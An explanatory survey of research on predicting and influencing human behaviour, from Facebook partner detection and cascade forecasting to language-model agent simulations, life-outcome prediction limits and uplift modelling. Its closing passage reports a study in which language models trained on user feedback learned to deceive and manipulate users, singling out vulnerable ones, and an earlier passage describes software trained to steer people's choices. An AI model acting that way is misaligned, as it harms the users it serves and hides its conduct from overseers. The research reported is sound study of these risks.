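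The friend with whom someone shares the most mutual friends is often a colleague rather than a partner. Suppose Carla shares 20 friends with a colleague, all of whom work together and know one another. She shares only nine with her husband, but they include three of her colleagues, three relatives and three old classmates. Backstrom and Kleinberg's measure, dispersion, counts the pairs of mutual friends who are not friends with each other and have no other friend in common within Carla's circle. The colleague scores zero. If Carla's three groups have no contact with each other, her husband scores 27, the number of ways to pick two people from different groups. Dividing by the number of mutual friends gives him a score of 3.

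The table shows how often each method ranked the real partner first. The dispersion measure in the table also gives extra weight to mutual friends who have high dispersion themselves.

| Method | All users | Married | In a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most mutual friends | 24.7% | 32.1% | 13.2% |
| Highest dispersion | 50.6% | 60.7% | 34.4% |
| Most photos together | 41.5% | 44.9% | 34.7% |
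| Most visits to the person's profile | 30.1% | 21.0% | 44.1% |
| Machine learning with 120 measures | 70.5% | 71.6% | 68.2% |

For married users, the network alone was a better predictor of who their spouse was than photos or profile visits. Profile visits were better for relationships less than a year old, presumably because couples need time to meet each other's friends and relatives.

These results depend on knowing that the user has a partner. Backstrom and Kleinberg also used the network to predict whether people were single or in a relationship, and were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for always guessing the more common answer. Predictions based on age, gender, country and time on Facebook were right 67.9% of the time. Single people also have friends who know several parts of their lives, and even among married users the top-ranked friend was sometimes another relative.

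Most of the study identifies existing ties, but it also found that couples with high dispersion were less likely to change their status to "single" over the next 60 days. People may introduce a partner to more of the people they know because the relationship is going well, so this finding doesn't show that more introductions would prevent a breakup.

### How opinions spread

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of opinions in a network. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's:

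new opinion of i = Σ w_ij × old opinion of j

The weights w_ij for each person i add up to one. Suppose Lena, Tom and Yusuf rate a plan for a bypass 20, 40 and 100 out of 100. Lena gives half the weight to her own opinion and half to Tom's. Yusuf does the same. Tom gives half to his own and a quarter to each of the others. After one round:

- Lena: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30
- Tom: 0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 50
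- Yusuf: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 70

With more rounds, all three approach 50. Tom's starting opinion counts twice as much towards this result as Lena's or Yusuf's, because they both listen to him and not to each other. A campaigner who knew the weights could use such a model to decide whom to persuade first. In practice she would have to estimate them, for example from who replies to whom, but a reply may express contempt rather than respect.

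The basic model always ends in agreement if everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, and keeps some weight on their own opinion. Real communities, however, can argue about a bypass for decades. Later versions allow lasting disagreement by letting people keep some attachment to their first opinion or ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Both versions can produce a divided town, so we can't tell which is right just from seeing that a town is divided.

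### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The same problem affects agent-based models, in which many agents follow rules and the modeller observes the collective result. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Members of two groups occupy squares on a board, with some squares empty. Each agent wants at least a certain share of its neighbours, say 30%, to belong to its own group. An agent with fewer moves to an empty square, which changes the neighbourhoods it leaves and joins. Others may then move, and this continues until every agent is satisfied.

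Schelling showed that strong segregation doesn't require strong prejudice. In his model, every agent would accept being in a local minority, yet agents typically end up with about 70% of their neighbours from their own group.

Schelling did not show that mild preferences cause segregation in any actual city. Landlords who turn away one group could produce a similar map, as could a gap in income or a strong dislike of living among the other group. These explanations lead to different forecasts. If income is the cause, a rent subsidy for the poorer group should mix the neighbourhoods, but it would do little if landlords are turning people away. To choose between the explanations, a researcher needs other evidence, such as who moved, what they could afford and which applications landlords rejected.

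*Representing Micro-Macro Linkages by Actor-based Dynamic Network Models* (Snijders and Steglich, 2015) points out that actor-oriented models are also a kind of agent-based model. Unlike Schelling's models, which show what one chosen rule produces, they let researchers estimate the strength of several rules from data. The results still depend on which rules the researcher includes.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

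A modeller usually has only one history to compare with a simulation. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to an online music library with 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs.

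Some participants could see only the names of the songs and bands, while the others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", and people saw only the downloads from their own world. All the worlds started with the same songs, similar listeners and no downloads.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on the popular songs than among people who chose independently. Songs' popularity also varied between worlds by more than the usual chance difference between two sets of listeners. Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds, and the average difference was larger than between random halves of the independent group. Watts later gave the example of a song that independent listeners ranked 26th, which came first in one world and 40th in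 another.

The quality of the songs still mattered. Songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. A record company could have used the listeners' ratings to avoid the worst songs, but not to pick the winner reliably.

In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs were at the top of a list, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Part of this increase may have come from people clicking whatever was at the top, whether or not they cared about its popularity, so the first version is better evidence that people responded to one another's choices. A later experiment with 2,930 participants from a quite different population had similar results.

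In a further experiment, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*) reversed the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. Early downloads can therefore affect a song's later success even when they don't reflect its quality.

### Forecasting a cascade after the first shares

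The music experiment suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from what happens early on. If so, forecasts should improve once the first few choices are known. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, tested this on cascades of Facebook photos, in which people share a photo with their friends, who share it with theirs.

Most cascades are tiny, so a program that always predicted "it will stay small" would look accurate. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by taking all the photos that had reached k shares and predicting whether each would pass the median final size for that group. By definition, about half do. The sizes roughly follow a power law, for which the median is

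f(k) = 2^(1/(α − 1)) × k

With α close to 2, as it was on Facebook, this is about 2k, so the task is to predict whether a cascade will double. If this pattern continued at every size, of 1,000 photos that reached 5 shares, about 500 would reach 10 and about 5 would reach 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues studied 150,572 photos that had been shared at least five times. After a photo's fifth share, their model predicted with 79.5% accuracy whether it would reach ten, compared with 50% for guessing. Timing was by far the most useful information, and a photo that was spreading quickly was likely to keep spreading, whatever it showed. The model was 78.0% accurate with timing alone, 63.7% with facts about whoever posted the photo, and 55.8% with the photo's content and caption.

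Predictions also improved as a cascade grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with 5 would reach 10. Accuracy was above 80% for photos from pages, such as those of companies and celebrities, but just under 70% for photos from ordinary users. A page's followers receive its photos directly, while a user's photo depends more on being passed from friend to friend.

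Many people had uploaded the same photos, which gave Cheng and colleagues a natural version of the parallel worlds. One or a few uploads of a photo usually received most of its shares. Yet when the model was given the beginnings of ten cascades of the same photo, it was right 49.7% of the time about which would become the largest, compared with 10% for a random guess.

The two studies are compatible, because chance has already had some of its effect by the fifth share, and the model can use the result. But the uploads' audiences overlapped, so the uploads were not fully independent. Early uploads tended to do better, possibly because people had already seen the photo by the time the later ones appeared.

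Cheng and colleagues excluded photos with fewer than five shares, and ten shares is still a small number, so the 79.5% accuracy does not show that anyone can forecast which new photos will go viral. The model also reflects how Facebook distributed photos in June 2013. Facebook's software chose which posts people saw, so a change in that software could make past growth patterns unreliable for prediction.

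### Towns and platforms of language-model agents

Agents in Schelling's model follow one rule. With a language model, researchers can give each agent a biography and let it talk, so they can simulate situations that nobody has reduced to rules. Several of the researchers behind the thousand interviews had earlier built such a simulation, a small town called Smallville, described in *Generative Agents* (2023). GPT-3.5 generated what its 25 agents did and said.

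A language model can't use a whole life's events in every prompt, so the software keeps a record of each agent's experiences and selects a few whenever the agent has to act. Each memory gets a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

All three parts run from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent is deciding what to do this evening. Her breakfast was recent (0.9) but unimportant (0.1) and irrelevant (0.1), so it scores 1.1. Yesterday's invitation to a party scores 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.9, or 2.2, so the software puts it in the prompt and leaves out the breakfast. Occasionally, the language model writes reflections, which are general conclusions from several memories, such as "Klaus cares a lot about his research". The software stores these as new memories. The model also writes a plan for each day and revises it when something unexpected happens.

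The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the news spread from her to 12 others, and five of the 12 agents she had invited came. Nobody had written a rule for passing on invitations. The researchers also interviewed the agents and had people rank the answers by believability. Answers from agents with memory, reflection and planning ranked above those from simplified versions and those that human workers had written in character.

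Believable behaviour may be enough for a video game, but a forecaster needs to know whether a real invitation would reach 3 people, 13 or all 25. There was no real town to compare Smallville with. The share of pairs of agents who knew each other rose from 17% to 74% in two days, which seems fast even for a friendly town. Language models trained to be polite and helpful may start more conversations and accept more invitations than people would.

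Later simulations are much larger. OASIS, from 2024, can run up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit. A recommendation system selects the posts each agent receives, and the agent can share, comment on or ignore them. AgentSociety, from 2025, simulated more than 10,000 agents and about five million interactions in a city with jobs, shops and transport. Its developers used it to study polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and the effects of a hurricane.

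Simulating more agents lets researchers study effects that only appear in a crowd, but it doesn't correct an error that all the agents share, such as being too ready to repeat what they read.

### Generated networks and political sorting

Such a simulation also needs a network. Researchers can copy a real one, but they may not have access to it. In *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024), Chang and colleagues tested whether language models could create one instead. They gave a model descriptions of a group of people and had it decide who would be friends. The networks were more realistic when the model chose friends for one person at a time than when it produced the whole network at once.

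The generated networks resembled real ones in several ways, including how many ties people had and how often two friends of the same person were friends with each other. But the model sorted people by political party more than by any other characteristic, and more than people sort themselves in real networks. It seemed to underestimate sorting by race and religion.

Adding interests to the descriptions didn't correct this, because the language model had also generated the interests and based them on political stereotypes. Chang and colleagues suggest writing them by hand, although this would take too long for a large network.

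The error could seriously distort a simulation of how news spreads. Suppose people have six friends from their own party and four from the other, but a generated network gives them nine and one. A story then has a quarter as many routes from one party to the other. The simulation might show the story staying within one party even if every agent decided what to share exactly as a real person would. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the platform creates echo chambers. Newer language models may sort people differently, so a researcher should compare a generated network with data on real friendships before running simulations on it.

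### Which parts match real networks?

The best-supported claim is that language models can imitate some of the ways people choose whom to connect with. In 2025, Marios Papachristou and Yuan Yuan tested them on artificial networks and on real friendship, telephone and workplace networks. The models tended to choose similar people, friends of friends and people who already had many connections, as humans do, and the balance between these tendencies changed with the setting. Their choices also resembled those of people who answered the same questions in a survey. This evidence is about single choices, and small errors in them could still add up to an unrealistic network.

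Evidence about spread is more mixed. The OASIS paper compares simulated cascades with real ones from Twitter. The simulation roughly matched the real cascades' overall size and breadth, but its chains of sharing were too short. Its agents also followed the crowd more than people had in a similar experiment. A company could perhaps use such a simulation to compare how many people two posts would reach, but not to predict who would pass a rumour to whom.

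AgentSociety compared its agents' movements during a simulated hurricane with records of real movements, and found that travel fell and recovered similarly in both. But almost any sensible model would predict that people stay at home in a hurricane and go out again afterwards. A useful comparison would include a simple baseline, such as the average drop in travel during earlier storms.

Its results on polarisation are less certain. Agents became more extreme when they talked mostly to agents who agreed with them, and more moderate when they heard opposing views. This is plausible, but many articles about echo chambers describe the same pattern, and a language model trained on those articles could reproduce it whether or not it is true. Schelling's model avoids this problem because its agents were not trained on research about segregation.

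Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in 2025 and found that their validation was often weak and relied on whether the behaviour looked believable. They also argued that language models can make the older problems of agent-based modelling worse, because nobody can inspect the agents' rules. A modeller who gets a strange result from a Schelling model can change the 30% threshold and run it again, but a strange result from a simulated town of language models could come from the biographies, the wording of a prompt, the memory system or something in the training text.

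A simulation can also reproduce a network as it is and still be wrong about what would happen if somebody changed it. Researchers can check simulations against a few real experiments. In 2020, for example, a team working with Meta showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. A simulated platform should reproduce all three results before anyone uses it to redesign a real one. Because the findings were published in 2023, they may be in the training data of the simulation's language model, so the simulation should also reproduce the results of experiments that could not have been in that data.

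## How much of human behaviour could any model predict?

More data and further training have improved many of the forecasts described so far, but some error would remain even with the best possible model. To decide whether a weak result calls for better data or lower expectations, researchers therefore have to estimate how much of the error is removable.

### Six outcomes at age 15

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that invited researchers to predict what would happen to families in a long-running American study. The study followed children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Entrants received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers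 and the children, and had tested the children's vocabulary at home.

The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, the family's material hardship, and whether the family was evicted, the main caregiver was laid off, or the caregiver took part in job training. They received the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best of the 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), and with an R² of 0.05 it is 2.5% smaller.

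A simple regression with four variables did almost as well and beat many of the teams. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and combining them helped little. This suggests that a better method would not have gained much from the same data. In an interview with Maffeo and Rudin, Salganik doubted that a 13,001st variable would make a huge difference, but was unsure what would happen with a million times more families. Sara McLanahan, who had helped lead the study since the 1990s, said in a briefing from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or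 social scientists' theories are missing important variables.

### Luck or missing information?

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the average squared error into two parts:

average of (Y − f(X))² = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E(Y | X))²

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the study recorded about the child, and f(X) is the model's prediction. E(Y | X) is the true average grade among all children with identical records, and Var(Y | X) measures how much those children's grades vary. Lundberg and colleagues call the error from this variation "irreducible error" and the error from the difference between f(X) and E(Y | X) "learning error".

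Suppose children with identical records have an average grade of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and a model predicts 2.8 for all of them. Its average squared error is 0.6² + 0.2², or 0.40. A perfect model would predict 3.0 and still have an error of 0.36.

"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading name, because this error is irreducible only with the variables in X. Recording more about the children could lower it. Fudenberg and colleagues use the same minimum to calculate completeness.

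To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg's team interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction. Some of the errors came from events in the years between the last survey and the outcome. Bella began to struggle at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles spent one term doing his online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 that term, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs.

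Other causes were already present when the researchers collected the data. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was having difficulties, but no variable recorded this. Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of the survey's four options, but this did not convey that their relationship included physical fights and calls to the police.

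These accounts can't show how much of the total error each cause produces. Many children lose a parent without failing at school, and a family looking back on a bad year can usually find a reason for it. Charles's case suggests that some of the error came from the choice of outcome, since his average over several years would have been easier to predict than his grades in one term.

Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. More variables would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of children. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, a linear model would have 500,500 parameters to estimate from the 2,121 children in the training set. Lundberg and colleagues speculate that most long-term surveys have this problem.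 They allow for exceptions, such as next-day forecasts and outcomes that closely follow their own past values.

### Predicting deaths from national registers

Governments have records on far more people than any survey could follow. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) used Danish registers to train life2vec, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind large language models). They turned each person's life from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of short "sentences" made of codes. One might record a salary payment, the job and the municipality, and another a hospital diagnosis. The model first learned to fill in hidden codes and detect when events were out of order. Savcisens and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict which people aged 55 or younger would die in the four years from January 2016.

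The table shows its results beside those of simpler models. The first column is a correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the share of deaths the model identified and the share of survivors it identified. The F1 score combines precision (the share of people predicted to die who did) with recall (the share of deaths that the model identified):

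F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model and outcome | Correlation | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec, death | 0.41 | 78.8% | 0.44 |
| Recurrent neural network, death | 0.37 | 77.8% | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression, death | 0.15 | 63.9% | 0.20 |
| Age and sex only, death | 0.06 | 55.5% | 0.16 |
| life2vec, emigration | 0.17 | 73.1% | 0.13 |

A model with a balanced accuracy of 78.8% can be wrong about most of the deaths it predicts. Suppose 1,000 people in a group of 100,000 will die, and a model correctly identifies 79% of them and 79% of the survivors. It correctly predicts 790 deaths, but it also predicts death for 20,790 people who survive, so fewer than 4% of its predictions of death are correct. A program that predicted survival for everyone would be right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

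The F1 score is more informative here because it falls when a model produces many false positives. Together, life2vec's balanced accuracy and F1 score imply that roughly 30% of the people it predicted would die did. For emigration, the figure is only about 7%, although the balanced accuracy is nearly as high. Christina Silcox, a digital health researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, would not rely much on the individual predictions. She sees this as a limitation of the whole field rather than a fault in the researchers' methods.

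Savcisens and colleagues contrast their results with the Fragile Families Challenge and conclude that accurate individual predictions are possible. Their model beat simple models by a much wider margin than the best Challenge teams did. But its squared correlation is 0.17, close to the R² of 0.2 for grades in the Challenge, so the difference in absolute accuracy is smaller than it seems. This comparison is rough because yes-or-no predictions leave out how confident the model was. The deaths it failed to predict included two accidents and a heart attack, which work and hospital records may give little warning of.

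### Who will have a child?

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer competition that tested both kinds of data on the same question. In it, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some entries used a detailed survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and others used government registers covering about 6 million.

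The best F1 score was 0.76 with the survey and 0.59 with the registers. An adapted version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below an ensemble of decision trees. The entries date from 2024, and newer models might do better. But the best register model's score hardly rose once it was trained on about 100,000 people, so data on more people alone would probably not help much.

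The two best scores are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample (22% against 15%), which makes a high F1 easier to reach. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey score fell to 0.63. But when they tested both models on the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error.

The survey's main advantage was that it asked people about their plans. A regression that used only whether and when people intended to have a child had an F1 score of 0.64, and 62% of the survey entries failed to beat it. The best entries scored about three times as high as a regression on demographic facts such as age, education and existing children, but that baseline is very weak. It scored 0.19 on the registers, less than the 0.26 from predicting that everyone would have a child. The demographic regression predicted a birth only when the probability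 was above 50%, while several teams adjusted this threshold to raise their F1 score.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how well a model could do if chance in human reproduction were the only source of error. They simulated people who differed in age, whether they had a partner, and whether they wanted a child within three years. Couples who wanted one tried every month, and chance determined whether they conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a birth. Some other couples had a child because contraception failed. A model given all three facts about everyone reached an F1 score of 0.94 on a simulated survey when contraceptive failure caused 1% of births, and 0.86 when it caused 17%.

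The best survey model scored 0.24 below a perfect score of 1. According to the simulation, chance in reproduction accounts for between 0.06 and 0.14 of this gap, or between a quarter and somewhat more than half. Better models may not be able to close the rest, because the simulated people never changed their minds, split up or postponed having a child after losing a job, and nobody knows how well a model could predict such events. However, genetic or medical data might explain some of the variation counted as chance in the simulation.

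### Why location is easier to predict

People's movements are much more predictable than these outcomes. In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues estimated the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting a person's location in the next hour from their past locations. They used three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people and treated the nearest phone mast as the person's location.

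They first measured the entropy of each record, S, which is the average uncertainty about the next location once the earlier ones are known. An entropy of one bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely places. Someone who moved at random among 70 places would have an entropy of about 6.1 bits, but a typical person in the study had only about 0.8, because people return to a few places in a regular order. A result from information theory, Fano's inequality, turns the entropy into a limit on accuracy, Π:

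S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) × log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of places the person visits. H(Π) is the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the last term is the greatest possible uncertainty about where the person is if that guess is wrong. With S = 0.8 and N = 70, Π is about 0.93, which was also the average limit in the study.

The 93% figure is a mathematical limit for methods that use only the location record, if people's habits stay the same. No method is guaranteed to reach it, and a forecaster who can also see someone's calendar might exceed it.

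The limit is so high partly because people stay in the same place for many hours, especially at night. Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard showed in 2017 that it falls to about 71% for predicting the next place a person goes, rather than where they will be in the next time interval. That is still high when someone has dozens of places to choose from.

Movement also fits both exceptions that Lundberg and colleagues allowed for. The forecast covers only the next hour, and where someone was at this time yesterday is a good predictor of where they will be today. Three months of hourly records provide more than 2,000 observations of one person repeating their routines. By contrast, a family may be evicted once or never, so a model has to learn about eviction from other families.

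### Chaos in the brain

So far, the limits have depended on what researchers recorded. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that some of human behaviour may be unpredictable even for a system with unlimited intelligence and computing power. Their argument relies on chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties. If an error doubles every d hours, a forecaster who starts with an error e₀ and can tolerate an error E can look ahead for

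T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

If the error in a forecast doubles every hour, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten hours. Quantum physics also limits how precise any measurement can be, so a forecaster can't extend the horizon forever. Weather is the standard example, and detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days.

The mathematics of chaos is well established, and Heninger and Johnson cite evidence that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though not always. It is unknown whether uncertainty grows all the way from atoms to a person's decisions. Heninger and Johnson think it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but this is a conjecture about the whole brain.

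A system can be predictable even when its parts are chaotic. The molecules in a bicycle tyre move chaotically, but its pressure is easy to predict because their movements average out. Similarly, the phone records show that people keep regular routines for months, even if their neurons behave chaotically. Chaos could matter more when someone is almost equally drawn to two options and a tiny difference decides between them. Events outside the brain can also make behaviour unpredictable. Bella's grades, for example, fell after a death that could not have been in the model's data.

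### Sunstein and the central planners

The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* describes a working paper in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI prediction with economic planning. In the twentieth-century debate about whether governments could plan an economy, opponents such as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners could never collect enough of the information they needed. Sunstein thinks AI has the same problem, especially when the parts of a system influence one another.

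One of his examples is whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods, their moods and even the weather that morning. He concedes that a system that knew "everything about everything" might succeed, but claims that the data are practically impossible to collect. The parallel music worlds support his point about social influence, since the same songs had different degrees of success across worlds with similar listeners.

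His use of the Fragile Families Challenge is less convincing. According to The Regulatory Review, he describes the models as "only slightly better" than chance, which is fair for four of the outcomes but too harsh for grades and material hardship. The Challenge also tested only one set of variables, so its results can't show how well models would predict with richer data. Phones and online services now record much that no planner could have known, and the location study shows how useful such records can be for some forecasts. The comparison with planning is therefore a good reason to be cautious about predicting complex social outcomes, but researchers still have to test, for each outcome, how much of the uncertainty better data could remove.

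### Totals and corrections

Many uses of prediction don't require knowing what each person will do. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its individual movements are not, and Sunstein accepts that AI might give accurate probability ranges. Hayek also thought that a theory of a complex system could predict general patterns.

Suppose 100,000 people each have a 15% chance of having a child within three years, independently of one another. Nobody can say who will, but there is a 95% chance that the number who do will be within about 220 of 15,000. A city could use this forecast to plan nursery places.

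The calculation fails if something affects everyone at once. A recession that lowered the chance from 15% to 13% would reduce the expected number by 2,000, and that error would not average out in a larger population. Heninger and Johnson describe a similar exception in some chaotic systems, whose statistics themselves change unpredictably.

Readers discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong objected that an intelligent agent doesn't need to predict far ahead if it can act, observe the result and correct its course. One gave the example of pinball, where a skilled player keeps the ball where the next shot is controllable. Suppose an agent measures a situation with an error of 1%, and the error doubles every hour. A ten-hour forecast would be worthless, with an error of more than 1,000%, but an agent that measures again every hour never has an error above 2%. A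 navigation app similarly recalculates the route after a wrong turn it did not predict.

The ability to correct course answers the claim that unpredictability makes intelligence useless, but only while the agent has access to the system it is trying to control. As one reader pointed out, a chaotic system will stop doing what an agent wants once the agent loses contact with it. Correction is also of little use when someone has to commit to a decision at the start. A judge who refuses bail can't find out whether the defendant would have returned to court, and a bank can't easily take back a 25-year mortgage when the borrower loses his job in year three.

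## Does predicting people make it possible to influence them?

A model that accurately predicts whether borrowers will repay a mortgage can help a bank decide whether to grant one. The same model may be no help in deciding whether to phone customers who have missed a payment, because the bank then needs to know how many more of them will pay if it phones.

### Outcomes and effects

Suppose Ines buys a certain brand of coffee each week with probability 0.9, whether or not she sees an advert for it. For Omar, seeing the advert raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.45. Ines is easier to predict. A forecast that she will buy the coffee is right 90% of the time, while the best forecast for Omar, that he won't, is right 70% of the time without the advert and 55% with it.

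But Omar is the one worth advertising to. If 1,000 people like Ines see the advert, 900 will buy the coffee, and all 900 would have bought it anyway. If 1,000 people like Omar see it, 450 will buy the coffee, 150 of them because of the advert. A company that only counted purchases after adverts would conclude that the first group was twice as responsive.

Marketing researchers call the treatment effect of an advert or offer its uplift. Uplift can be negative. For example, a streaming company that writes to subscribers who seem likely to leave may remind some of them to cancel.

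To estimate uplift, researchers withhold the advert from some people at random, compare the two groups' purchase rates, and look for kinds of people for whom the difference is larger. This takes more data than predicting purchases, because chance affects both groups. With 1,000 people like Omar, half of whom see the advert, the typical error in the estimated effect is about 3 percentage points, twice the error in estimating a single purchase rate from all 1,000. Researchers could easily detect an effect of 15 points with that sample, but not an effect of one point.

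*LCM-Promo* (2026) describes an uplift model based on a language model fine-tuned on shopping records. The prompt describes the customer, the shopping session and the possible discounts. The probabilities the model assigns to its next piece of text are used as estimates of how likely each option is to be the smallest discount that would get the customer to buy. Suppose the model gives a 20% probability that a customer needs no discount, 40% that she needs 10% off, 10% that she needs 20% off, and 30% that neither discount would be enough. Her probability of buying is then 60% with a 10% discount and 70% with a 20% discount. On a $50 order, the expected cost of the discount rises from $3 to $7. The company would pay $4 to raise the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points, which is $40 for each extra order.

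In a live test on customers who had stopped ordering, the model increased purchases by 1% and cut the cost of promotions by 6%, compared with the company's existing method. One would expect the larger gain to be in cost if the model mainly avoided unnecessarily large discounts. The language model may not have been necessary, since a random forest trained on data from randomised trials did about as well in tests on past records.

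### Steering choices in the laboratory

Unlike an advertiser, who usually acts once and waits for the result, software in a laboratory can react to every choice a person makes and try to steer the next one. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first trained a neural network on records of people's choices in a simple task, so that it could predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and the ones that earn a high score become more likely. This takes far more practice than volunteers could provide, so the adversary practised on the network instead. Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on real people.

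In the first task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares, hoping for a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to steer people towards one particular square. It had to place the same number of rewards on each square, so it could not simply reward one of them more often. But it could place some rewards where people would probably not collect them, so that those rewards had little influence. For example, if the network predicted a 90% chance that someone would choose the left square, a reward on the right would probably go uncollected but still count towards the right square's total. People chose the target square about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without steering.

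In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and do nothing when they saw another. When the adversary chose the order of the symbols, people made about a quarter more mistakes than when the order was random. In the third task, people decided how much money to invest with the adversary, which decided how much to return. In one version its goal was to earn as much as possible, and in the other to make both sides' earnings equal. In both versions, it moved the results towards its goal.

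The adversary needed to predict both what people would do next and how they would react to each possible arrangement of rewards. The network could estimate these reactions because it had learned from records in which the rewards varied. The adversary also controlled everything that happened in the task. A shop sees only part of what its customers do, and it has much less control because they can go elsewhere or ask a friend. People also have more reason to think carefully about taking a job than about clicking on a square. The experiments show that software can exploit the way people learn from rewards, but they provide little evidence about how far it could change an important decision.

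*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) considers a more realistic setting, in which software at work recommends a decision and explains why. It examines whether somebody with a model of how people react to explanations could use it to choose explanations that push them towards a particular decision.

### Recommendations that change what people like

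A system can learn to steer people even if nobody intends it to. Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post a user sees, are often designed to maximise how much people watch or click. Suppose Hana watches 60% of the cookery videos that an app offers her and 30% of the conspiracy videos. If the app maximises the chance that she watches the next video, it will offer her cookery, and she will watch about 60 of the next 100 videos.

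Now suppose that seeing conspiracy videos gives her a taste for them. She watches an average of 60% of the first 20 and 90% of the other 80, or 84 in total. An app trained by reinforcement learning to maximise views over the whole period could therefore learn to start with conspiracy videos. Its forecasts would also improve, because someone who watches 90% of what she is offered is easier to predict than someone who watches 60%. This is another case of what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering.

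*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to detect how a recommender system would change users' preferences before a company releases it. Developers train a model of how people's preferences change with what they see, then use it to simulate the new system's effects. They compare the results with two standards, the preferences people had at the start and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They can then penalise the system during training if its recommendations would do badly by these standards. In simulations, penalised systems stayed much closer to both.

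Neither standard is obviously right. Someone who discovers jazz through an app no longer has the preferences she started with, and she may be glad of the change. The method also has to infer preferences from choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this requires assumptions that behaviour alone can't confirm. The paper acknowledges that there is no direct record of people's preferences to check against. It suggests testing whether the model predicts their behaviour, which would at least catch a badly wrong model.

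Language models can learn to steer people in a similar way if developers train them to win users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

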